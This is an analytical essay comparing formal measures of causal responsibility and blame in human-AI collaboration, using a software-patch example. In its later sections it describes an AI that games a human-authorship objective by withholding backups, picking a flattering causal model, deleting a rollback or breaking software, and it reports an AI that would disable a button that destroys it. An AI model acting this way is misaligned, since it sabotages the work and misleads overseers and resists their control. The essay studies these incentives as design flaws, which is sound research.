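An action's overall blameworthiness is the highest value it gets when compared with each alternative. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Here δ is 1, but the cost of the alternative may bring his blameworthiness close to 0. The modeller chooses N and, to some extent, which variables count as costs.

Let q be the probability that the AI's patch works. Ignoring costs, the human's patch raises the probability of a repair from q to 1, so δ = 1 − q. With q = 0.9, the human's score is 0.1. The score is the same whether the 0.9 comes from one system or from nine redundant sub-agents, and it doesn't depend on whose patch goes in first. The measure therefore avoids two of the problems with the Chockler-Halpern score.

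But someone has to supply the probabilities, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't always want to use the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings may honestly believe that it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities that the warnings supported. Suppose a developer has missed the announcement that the AI repairs most faults, and gives the AI's patch a 10% chance of working. The developer's own patch scores 0.9 by the developer's probabilities and 0.1 by the probabilities the developer should have had.

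The list of alternatives also matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that if Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob gets a score of 1 for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot Tom. They therefore define praiseworthiness for good outcomes. It requires that the agent intended the outcome, and it compares the action with a single default action, usually doing nothing. As with the normality ranking, this solves the problem of the unused veto only if ignoring a release is the default.

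Praise should also grow with effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's printed formula adds (1 − δ) × (N − c(a₀) + c(a)) / N to δ, where a₀ is the default action. The fraction exceeds 1 whenever the action has a higher cost than the default, but they introduced the formula to keep praise from going above 1, so this can't be what they meant. Using (c(a) − c(a₀)) / N instead gives the behaviour they describe. If doing nothing has cost 0, the patch has cost 2 and N is 10, the human's praise is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

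Their final definition uses the cost of the lowest-cost action that would have worked at least as well. If a ready-made fix costing 0.5 was also available but nobody used it, the praise falls by roughly half, to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

Blame is also hard to assign within groups. When many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse, each can reasonably believe that the others would have caused the collapse anyway, so each gets little blame. Similarly, if the human and the AI are each certain that the other's patch will work, both get 0 for a repair they both made. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent and then dividing that agent's blame among them, and they think the Chockler-Halpern score could help with the division. According to *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Friedenberg and Halpern later used the Shapley value for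 it. Both methods count the group's members, so the number of sub-agents matters again.

### Requiring a cause as well

A measure that uses only probabilities can assign responsibility to someone whose action did not contribute to the outcome. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) holds an agent responsible only if its action caused the outcome and it believed it could have avoided responsibility for that outcome by acting differently.

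He builds on a 2012 account by Braham and van Hees. They count an action as a cause if it belongs to a set of events that guarantees the outcome but would no longer do so without the action. The human's patch guarantees the repair by itself, so it is a cause no matter how many AI patches there are. To be responsible, the agent must also have passed up an action that was less likely to cause the outcome. As Beckers reconstructs it, their model links everyone's strategies to the outcome through one equation, so it can't represent whose patch went in first.

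Beckers allows chains of such causes, but also requires that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same path. If the model includes the merge variables, a patch that came too late is not a cause under this definition. Beckers applies the definition to two assassins, one slightly faster than the other, and concludes that the slower one isn't responsible for the death. Baier and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in a very similar case.

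He also changes the condition on beliefs. In one of his examples, two switches can set off a bomb through different detonators. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first switch. If the assassin turns on the second, the probability of an explosion rises from 60% to 100%, but the probability that his choice causes the explosion falls from 60% to 40%, because leaving his switch off would help trigger one of the detonators if his partner acted. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the assassin would escape responsibility.

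Beckers therefore compares actions first by the probability of the outcome, and by the probability of causing it only when the outcome is equally likely whichever action is chosen. The second comparison covers cases like a firing squad, where each member knows that the others will shoot but could still have chosen not to be one of the killers.

If an agent meets both conditions, the degree of responsibility is

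d = [Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ))

Here a″ is the action that makes the outcome least likely. If several actions tie, it is the one least likely to cause the outcome. α is the weight given to causing the outcome, and Beckers doesn't fix its value. When either patch is enough, the human's degree of responsibility is (1 − q) + α. With q = 0.9, this is 0.6 for α = 0.5 and 1.1 for α = 1.

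If the AI expects the human's patch to work only half the time, the AI's degree of responsibility is 0.5 + α, so the more reliable party is assigned more responsibility. This agrees with what Icard and colleagues found in people's judgements when either of two actions is enough to produce the outcome.

Splitting the AI doesn't change the human's degree, provided q stays the same, but the choice of variables still does. A human whose patch went in too late gets 0.6 in the model with only H, A and O, and 0 once we add HM and AM. The degree also depends on which options the human has. A supervisor who can only approve or ignore a release gets 0 for it, but if a veto is possible, ignoring the release gets 1 + α.

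### Using the agent's own chances as the baseline

*Brute Luck and Responsibility* (Vallentyne, 2010) measures an agent's responsibility for an outcome by how much their choice raised its objective chance. The baseline is the outcome's chance just before the choice, given that the agent would make some autonomous choice, rather than its chance under a particular alternative action. The agent must also have believed, or had good reason to believe, that the choice would raise the chance by that much. For example, someone who punctures a tyre in excellent condition bears more responsibility for the flat than someone who punctures a tyre that was likely to fail anyway.

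Let h be the chance that the human will choose to write a working patch. Before the choice, the chance of a repair is h + (1 − h)q, and after it the chance is 1. The increase is therefore

(1 − h)(1 − q)

With h = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this gives 0.05, the same value that the older measure SP has in the comparison with Icard and colleagues' formula.

This measure handles far-fetched options better than the others do because it weights each option by how likely the agent was to choose it, so nobody has to decide whether to include the far-fetched ones. If there was a 5% chance that the supervisor would veto a release, not vetoing it raised the chance of release from 0.95 to 1, so the supervisor's score is 0.05.

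A drawback is that dependable people get scores close to zero. A developer who was 99% likely to write the patch scores 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and if earlier events had made the choice certain, the score would be 0. Vallentyne accepts that nobody is responsible for outcomes if determinism is true. He also admits that his framework requires choices to have objective chances, and that the existence of such chances is controversial.

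We still have to decide which choice to score. Suppose the developer was undecided on Monday, decided that evening to fix the fault, and by Tuesday morning was 99% likely to go ahead. Monday's choice scores 0.05 and Tuesday's scores 0.001. Vallentyne avoids this problem by considering only an agent's first choice, which is reasonable in an exploratory paper but doesn't help with a developer who has been working for years.

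### Frameworks for AI systems

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* concerns systems in which an AI makes the decision when it is confident and passes the case to a person when it isn't. The baseline is a policy where people make every decision. The system is to blame for a type of error to the extent that it makes the error more likely than the baseline would, with a discount for the cost it saves.

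Under the framework, responsibility for a particular error depends on whether the human-only policy would also have made it. If not, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases are responsible. If so, the person is responsible when the AI asked for help, and the AI and the designer are responsible when it didn't. In this last case, the AI is responsible even though asking would not have prevented the error, because the framework's standard is that the AI should always have considered asking.

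This removes the need to count parts, but it still takes the parties, the standard and the human-only reference as given. Suppose the mixed system is wrong in 8% of cases, people alone in 5% and the AI alone in 12%. Before any discount, the system's blame is 0.03 if the reference is people alone and 0 if it is the AI alone. If the AI's help lowers the chance of the fault remaining from 40% to 0, nobody is to blame, and a framework for unwanted outcomes has no rule for crediting the human.

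*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) again uses the Shapley value and adds chance events. A group's worth is the lowest probability that everyone outside the group could give the outcome while the group's members do what they actually did.

In their example, two cars approach a junction in the snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.2 if only the first had. The first car's share is therefore ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first car gets more because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided.

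Mu and Najib also extend a formal logic so that a program can check statements about these shares, and they show how to find stable strategies for agents that weigh responsibility against reward. Throughout, they take the players, their possible actions, the probabilities and a time limit as given.

When both patches are certain to work, the human and the AI each get 1/2, but the human gets 1/10 if the AI has nine redundant parts. The scores also depend on powers that go unused. Suppose the AI has permission to delete the human's patch but doesn't. The human's patch no longer guarantees a repair, because the AI could delete it, while the AI's patch still does. The AI's share rises to 1 and the human's falls to 0, although both act as they did before.

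The assumption that outsiders try to prevent the outcome makes sense for a crash, but less so for a repair. Mu and Najib remark that for desirable outcomes one could instead assume that outsiders try to bring them about, and they conjecture that their results would still hold. Under that assumption, every group in the patches example would have a worth of 1 and every share would be 0. More generally, fixing another player's action as what they actually did can never raise the best result the rest could achieve, so no share could be positive. This version therefore can't be used to credit anyone with a success, though it might measure how far a team fell short.

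### The choices that remain

The table gives the human's score under each measure, with q = 0.9 for the measures that use probabilities, h = 0.5 for Vallentyne's and α = 0.5 for Beckers's. In the last column, the AI is certain to write the patch, and the human could veto the release but ignores it. If the human had no veto, every entry in that column would be 0.

| Measure | Either patch is enough | AI split into nine redundant parts | Ignored release, veto possible |
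|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler-Halpern score | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Baier and colleagues, causal kind | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Mu and Najib | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blame formula without costs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Beckers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Vallentyne, 5% chance of a veto | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Vallentyne's measure comes closest to replacing the modeller's choices with facts, if objective chances exist. But the last three measures avoid the problem of grain only for the AI's side, so someone still has to decide what counts as one action. In the earlier case, a developer works without an AI and submits a spare patch. If we treat the two submissions as one action, that action raises the probability of a repair from 0 to 1, and δ is 1. If we treat them as two, neither raises the probability, because the other already guarantees a repair, and δ is 0 for both.

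All of these measures depend on choices about agents, options and reference behaviour. To say how much someone contributed, we have to compare what happened with a case where that person acted differently, so we have to decide what they would have done instead and what everyone else would have done. A game tree, a default action or a probability distribution can record these decisions, but someone has to make them before we can score the human's part in the repair.

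## What the dependence does to an AI that maximises human authorship

An AI with the human-authorship objective J uses the score to choose its actions, so changing the causal model can change what it does. Suppose the human's patch works with probability 0.8 and the AI's works independently with probability 0.9. The AI can leave the repair to the human, write a patch as well, or do the repair alone. The chance of a repair is 0.80 if only the human writes a patch, 0.90 if only the AI does, and 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 if both do.

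### Three policies under three models

The simple model has variables only for the human's patch (H), the AI's patch (A) and the outcome (O), with O = H OR A. If the human and the AI both write patches, there is a 0.08 chance that only the human's works, which gives it a score of 1, and a 0.72 chance that both work, which gives it a score of 1/2. The expected score for the human's patch is therefore 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44.

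The merge model also records which patch goes in first. If the human's patch always goes in first, it scores 1 whenever it works, so its expected score is 0.80.

In the veto model, the human can stop any release. To use this model, we have to extend J to also credit the human for letting a release go ahead. Every successful repair then depends on the human, so J equals the chance of a repair.

| What the AI does | Chance of a repair | J, simple model | J, merge model | J, veto model |
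|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the repair to the human | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Writes a patch as well | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Works alone | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Under the simple model, the AI withholds its patch, even though this lowers the chance of a repair by 18 percentage points. Making the AI's patch more reliable doesn't change this. If the human's patch works with probability p and the AI's with probability q, then J is p when only the human writes a patch and p(1 − q/2) when both do. The second value is always lower, and it falls as q rises.

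Under the merge model, writing a backup leaves J unchanged, so the AI has no reason to write one. Under the veto model, the AI writes a patch. If its only options were to leave the repair to the human or do it alone, it would do it alone, which the objective was meant to prevent.

A designer could also reward the AI for the repair, by having it maximise the chance of a repair plus λJ, where λ is the weight on authorship. Under the simple model, the AI then writes a backup only if 0.18 > 0.36λ, so λ must be below 1/2. Under the other two models, it writes one whatever λ is. The designer therefore has to choose a causal model before setting λ.

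The AI could also wait and write a patch only if the human's fails, which most teams would probably want. The chance of a repair is again 0.98. If the model has a variable for the AI's patch, the test can hold it at its actual value of 0, so J is 0.80. Chockler's 2016 way of counting lowers J to 0.44. If we treat the AI's readiness to step in as background, the human gets credit only when the AI's patch would have failed, and J is 0.08.

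### How the AI could raise J

If J doesn't specify a model, the AI can choose one that suits its plan. An AI that writes a patch alongside the human could use the veto model and report a human score of 0.98 instead of 0.44, without changing the software. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that, in its own approach, the choice of granularity and possible goals could similarly produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models. With J, the convenient model can even be accurate, because all three models have correct equations. An AI that has to use one fixed model can't do this, but one that learns or updates its model might.

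The AI could also help in ways that the model leaves out. Suppose that, instead of writing a patch, it sets up an automatic rollback that works 90% of the time. The chance of a repair is 0.98, as it was with two patches. J is 0.44 if the rollback has its own variable, but 0.80 if the model omits it, because the human then seems to have had no backup.

A more complete model doesn't always solve this. Suppose the AI sends the developer a finished fix to paste in, which works with probability 0.9. The developer's action is pivotal, so J is 0.90, which is higher than when the developer writes the patch unaided. Adding a variable for the AI's message also gives the AI a score of 1, but it doesn't lower the developer's score, because the scores aren't shares of a fixed total.

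Developers could look for such incentives before they deploy the AI. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes work by Everitt and colleagues, who use causal influence diagrams to identify what an agent has an incentive to control. But they start from a given causal graph, so their analysis would reveal the incentive to use a rollback only if the graph included the rollback.

Even with a complete model and no hidden help, the AI could change the situation to make the human pivotal. If the team already has the rollback, deleting it raises J from 0.44 to 0.80 and lowers the chance of a repair from 0.98 to 0.80. The AI could also do all the work and make the release wait for the developer to click a button. If the developer clicks 99% of the time, J is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which is again higher than if the AI left the repair to the human.

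The AI might even have a reason to break the software. If no fault occurs, a human has nothing to repair and J is 0. If the AI causes a fault and leaves the human to fix it, J is 0.80.

### Fixing the model in advance

If the designers choose the variables, options and defaults before the AI starts work, the AI can't switch causal models to suit its plan. The designers still have to choose well, because the simple model leads the AI to withhold backups and the veto model makes J equal to the chance of a repair.

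A fixed model also becomes outdated. When the team adds a new tool, the AI can help through that tool without lowering J. The designers could update the model, but each time they would have to choose a model again, possibly with advice from an AI that knows the software better than they do. Fixing the model also doesn't stop the AI from deleting a rollback or adding a button, since those are real changes to the software.

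### Letting the people affected choose

Perhaps the people who work on the software should choose the model. They may disagree, so we would need a way to combine their models. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, study this problem for a policymaker advised by several experts. They report a proof by Bradley, Dietrich and List that no method of merging causal models can meet a certain set of arguably reasonable conditions.

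Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this result by merging only compatible models. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model's description of what the variable depends on can take precedence, and the other model is consistent with it about how that dependence works. They argue that their merged models meet all but one of the conditions, and that the remaining one is unreasonable. In a precise sense, what holds in either original model also holds in the merged one.

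But merging models doesn't preserve the scores. Suppose the developer uses the simple model and a release engineer uses the merge model. They agree about every intervention on the variables they share, so we can merge their models, and the result is the engineer's model. When both patches work, the human scores 1 in the merged model but 1/2 in the developer's. Alrajeh and colleagues don't face this problem, because they want to choose interventions, and their definition of an intervention doesn't depend on any definition of cause.

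They also find that experts' models are often incompatible in real cases, such as studies of crime prevention and radicalisation in prisons, so they propose weaker conditions and a way to merge only the parts on which the experts agree. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the approach to experts who disagree about the causal structure because they specialise in different things. This might work for a developer who knows the code and an engineer who knows the rollback, but it's less clear how it would help if both know all the facts and disagree about whether the rollback is background.

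The people choosing the causal model may also have an interest in the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI, because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editorial standards. Developers with the same worry would have a reason to prefer a causal model with no variable for the AI's help.

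They might also want the model to include who chose how to do the work, which affected people's ratings in Carro and Lagnado's stories about the bank hack. None of the three repair models does.

### Requiring the models to agree

Another option is to use several models and give the human the lowest credit that any of them assigns. The lowest values of J in the table are 0.80 if the AI leaves the repair to the human, 0.44 if it writes a patch as well, and 0 if it works alone. The AI would therefore withhold its patch, as it does under the simple model. Adding a model that treats the AI's patch as background lowers the value for writing a patch as well from 0.44 to 0.08. If there is also a rollback that always works and one model treats it as background, the lowest value is 0 for every policy, so J no longer helps the AI choose.

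Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a similar trade-off for blame. They study how to divide the blame for a team's poor performance when the agents' policies are uncertain. One of their methods gives each agent the lowest Shapley value it has under any plausible set of policies, so uncertainty never increases an agent's blame. They call this property Blackstone consistency, after the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

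Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their methods in simulations with two agents on a grid and four on a graph. Using a single best guess about the agents' policies typically gave an agent too much blame. The cautious method never did, but it assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew. They point out that giving everyone a score of 0 would be perfectly robust and completely uninformative. In their case, one of the plausible policies is the real one, so the lowest score across those policies can't exceed the correct score. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the models of the repair, which don't give us a correct score.

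We could instead say that one policy is better than another for authorship only if it ranks higher under every model. In the table, this is true of only one pair of policies, with writing a patch alongside the human ranking above working alone. This rules out working alone. The AI could then choose between the other two policies by the chance of a repair, so it would write a patch alongside the human. This seems sensible, since it keeps the human involved and repairs the fault 98% of the time.

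Whether any two policies rank the same way under every model depends on which models we include. Suppose a fourth model counts a veto as an option only for the AI's patch, on the grounds that developers don't veto their own work. As before, we credit the human with their highest-scoring action. If the AI works alone, J is 0.90. If both write patches, the human scores 1 when only one patch works and 1/2 when both do, so J is 0.26 × 1 + 0.72 × 1/2 = 0.62. Under this model, the AI scores higher by working alone than by writing a patch alongside the human, so no pair of policies has the same ranking under all four models.

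### Averaging over models

Chockler and Halpern already have a way to average scores over models, which they call degree of blame. They represent an agent's uncertainty by a set K of situations, each consisting of a model M and a context u, and give each situation a probability. The degree of blame for setting X to x, with outcome φ, is

db = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr((M with X set to x, u), X = x, φ)

where the sum runs over the situations in K that the agent considered possible before acting. It covers uncertainty both about the facts and about how the world works. Suzy's earlier average of 5/8, or 1/2 if Billy's miss is not allowable, is a degree of blame.

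In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

If we average J over the three models with equal weights, we get 0.80 for leaving the repair to the human, 0.74 for writing a patch as well, and 0.30 for working alone. The AI therefore doesn't write a patch, but the margin is small. It would write one if the veto model had more than twice the weight of the simple model. The merge model's weight doesn't affect this choice, because J is 0.80 for both policies under that model.

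Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how we list the models. Suppose we list the veto model twice, once with a veto button and once with a phone call that stops the release. There are now four models, and the two policies tie at 0.80. If we add a third version where the human can unplug the server, J for writing a patch rises to about 0.84, and the AI writes one.

Evidence can settle the weights when the models disagree about facts. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his field, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone is ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a 1/3 chance that he wouldn't have caught it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which corresponds to $100. Similarly,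 we could use a merge log to find out whose patch went in first, but not to decide how much weight to give the veto model.

We also have to decide whether to use the beliefs the AI had or those it should have had, as with the doctor who prescribed a drug without reading the warnings. An AI that never checked for a rollback could sincerely expect a human score of 0.80, when checking would have lowered it to 0.44. If we use the beliefs the AI should have had, someone has to decide how much it should have checked.

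### Tracing contributions in practice

We could also try to record contributions while people and AI systems work together. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program called CoTrace that reads a conversation between a person and an AI and estimates how much each of them shaped the goal. Language models do most of the analysis:

- They split the conversation into small actions, such as requests and suggestions, and label each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
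- They list the requirements that the result has to meet, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" for a travel plan.
- They judge which actions influenced each requirement. An explicit connection gets 4 or 5 points, and an indirect one gets 1 to 3.
- CoTrace then adds up the points for each speaker.

Kim and colleagues used CoTrace on 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for 11–26% of the goal shaping and 96–99% of the execution. Its share of the shaping was larger for more specific goals. In data analysis, for instance, the AI introduced 47% of the individual requirements. How much the AI appears to have shaped the work therefore depends on whether one counts broad goals or detailed requirements.

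CoTrace also depends on how finely the language model divides the requirements. When Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they got about 2.7 times as many requirements, and the share traced to the AI rose from 37% to 77%. The smaller model's mistakes probably explain some of this, and the results from Claude 4.5 Sonnet were closer to those from GPT-5.2. One of the researchers checked a sample of the default labels by hand and accepted over 90% of them. This shows that the labels are reasonable, but other ways of dividing the same requirements may be too.

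The point system is another modelling choice. One explicit request can count as much as five weak hints, and a different scale would change each speaker's share. CoTrace also doesn't test what would have happened without an action. If the AI suggests a rest stop that the user was about to ask for, the AI gets the credit. This avoids the question of whether a backup counts as background, but it also means CoTrace can't show whether anyone was pivotal.

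Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. When they encouraged the simulated user to be vague, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. This seems right, since a vague user leaves more decisions to the assistant.

Another result raises a greater concern about using CoTrace as an objective. Assistants that had to send a message before each tool call contributed to 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for assistants that could act without one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the messages gave the assistant more chances to propose plans. But CoTrace only counts requirements that someone states, so it misses decisions an assistant makes silently. An AI could therefore appear less influential by carrying out its plans without explaining them.

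In a study of ten people who planned trips with an AI, nine said CoTrace's analysis showed them something they hadn't noticed about the collaboration. On average, they lowered their rating of their own part in the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, though the numbers on the screen may have influenced them. But CoTrace can also miss human contributions. One participant, who had used the AI's suggestions as a template and picked the ones they liked, complained that CoTrace missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items."

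People can also draw very different conclusions from the same trace. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to review students' conversations with an AI. The two reviewers broadly agreed about how the students had used it, but one gave a student a 0 and the other kept the original grade of 100. Ye argues that a trace can provide evidence for such decisions but can't determine whether the AI's contribution was legitimate, whether it should reduce someone's credit, or who is responsible if it causes harm.

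### Using rules about process

If the score causes so many problems, we might do without it. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law sometimes does. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each of them has degree of responsibility 1/2. But if Billy is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", at which a person must be able to explain a decision, endorse it, answer objections and take responsibility for correcting it. In the patch example, a developer might have to explain why the chosen patch works before releasing it, and deal with any problems it causes. The AI could then write a backup patch without anyone having to calculate how much credit the human loses.

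Ye prefers this to asking whether someone used AI. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML banned AI use in one of its two reviewing tracks and used hidden prompts to find possible violations. Such a test can show that a reviewer used AI, but not whether the reviewer understood and agreed with the criticisms. Someone who used AI only to improve the wording might fail, even though they could defend every point in the review.

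Checkpoints also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide which judgments need an owner and how to check that the person understands them, and a developer could pass by repeating the AI's explanation. Checkpoints identify who will answer for the repair, who may not be the person who brought it about. Ye's paper is a short workshop position paper and doesn't test whether checkpoints work.

### Measuring what people are able to do

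We could also reward the AI for what humans are able to achieve, without asking who caused a particular outcome. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does this by considering every goal g that a person might have, and the probability C(g) that they would reach it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, measured in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where 2 is the suggested value of an adjustable exponent that favours goals the person can reach reliably.

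Suppose the developer might want to repair the fault or to leave it in place, perhaps to study it. The set of goals must also include one that the present situation already satisfies, which adds 1 to the sum. If we ignore the discount and the AI leaves everything to the developer, the sum is 1 + 0.8² + 1² = 2.64, which gives the developer 1.40 bits of power. If the AI always writes a patch and the developer can't stop it, the developer can get the fault repaired with probability 0.98 but can leave it in place with probability only 0.1, and so has 0.98 bits. If the AI writes a patch only when asked, the developer can do either reliably and has 1.57 bits.

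The grain of the goals still matters. If working software would let the developer pursue any one of four different goals, we can replace the single goal of a repair with these four:

| What the AI does | Power, repair is one goal | Power, repair divided into four goals |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the repair to the developer | 1.40 | 2.19 |
| Always writes a patch | 0.98 | 2.28 |
| Writes a patch on request | 1.57 | 2.55 |

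Always writing a patch is now better than leaving the repair to the developer, but writing one on request is best in both columns. Writing on request would remain at least as good as the other two policies however we divided the goals, because it makes every goal at least as easy to reach as they do. With the authorship score, however, dividing the AI into redundant parts is enough to change the result.

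The measure also handles unused options better. It depends on what the person would actually do when pursuing each goal, so a veto button they have two seconds to press raises the measure only slightly, but someone still has to supply the model of how the person would behave.

An AI with this objective might behave badly in other ways. In a simplified case analysed in the paper, it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about what others will do if this helped them coordinate. The paper suggests penalising the AI for such false beliefs. Its results come from simplified examples, and it leaves tests with real people to future work.
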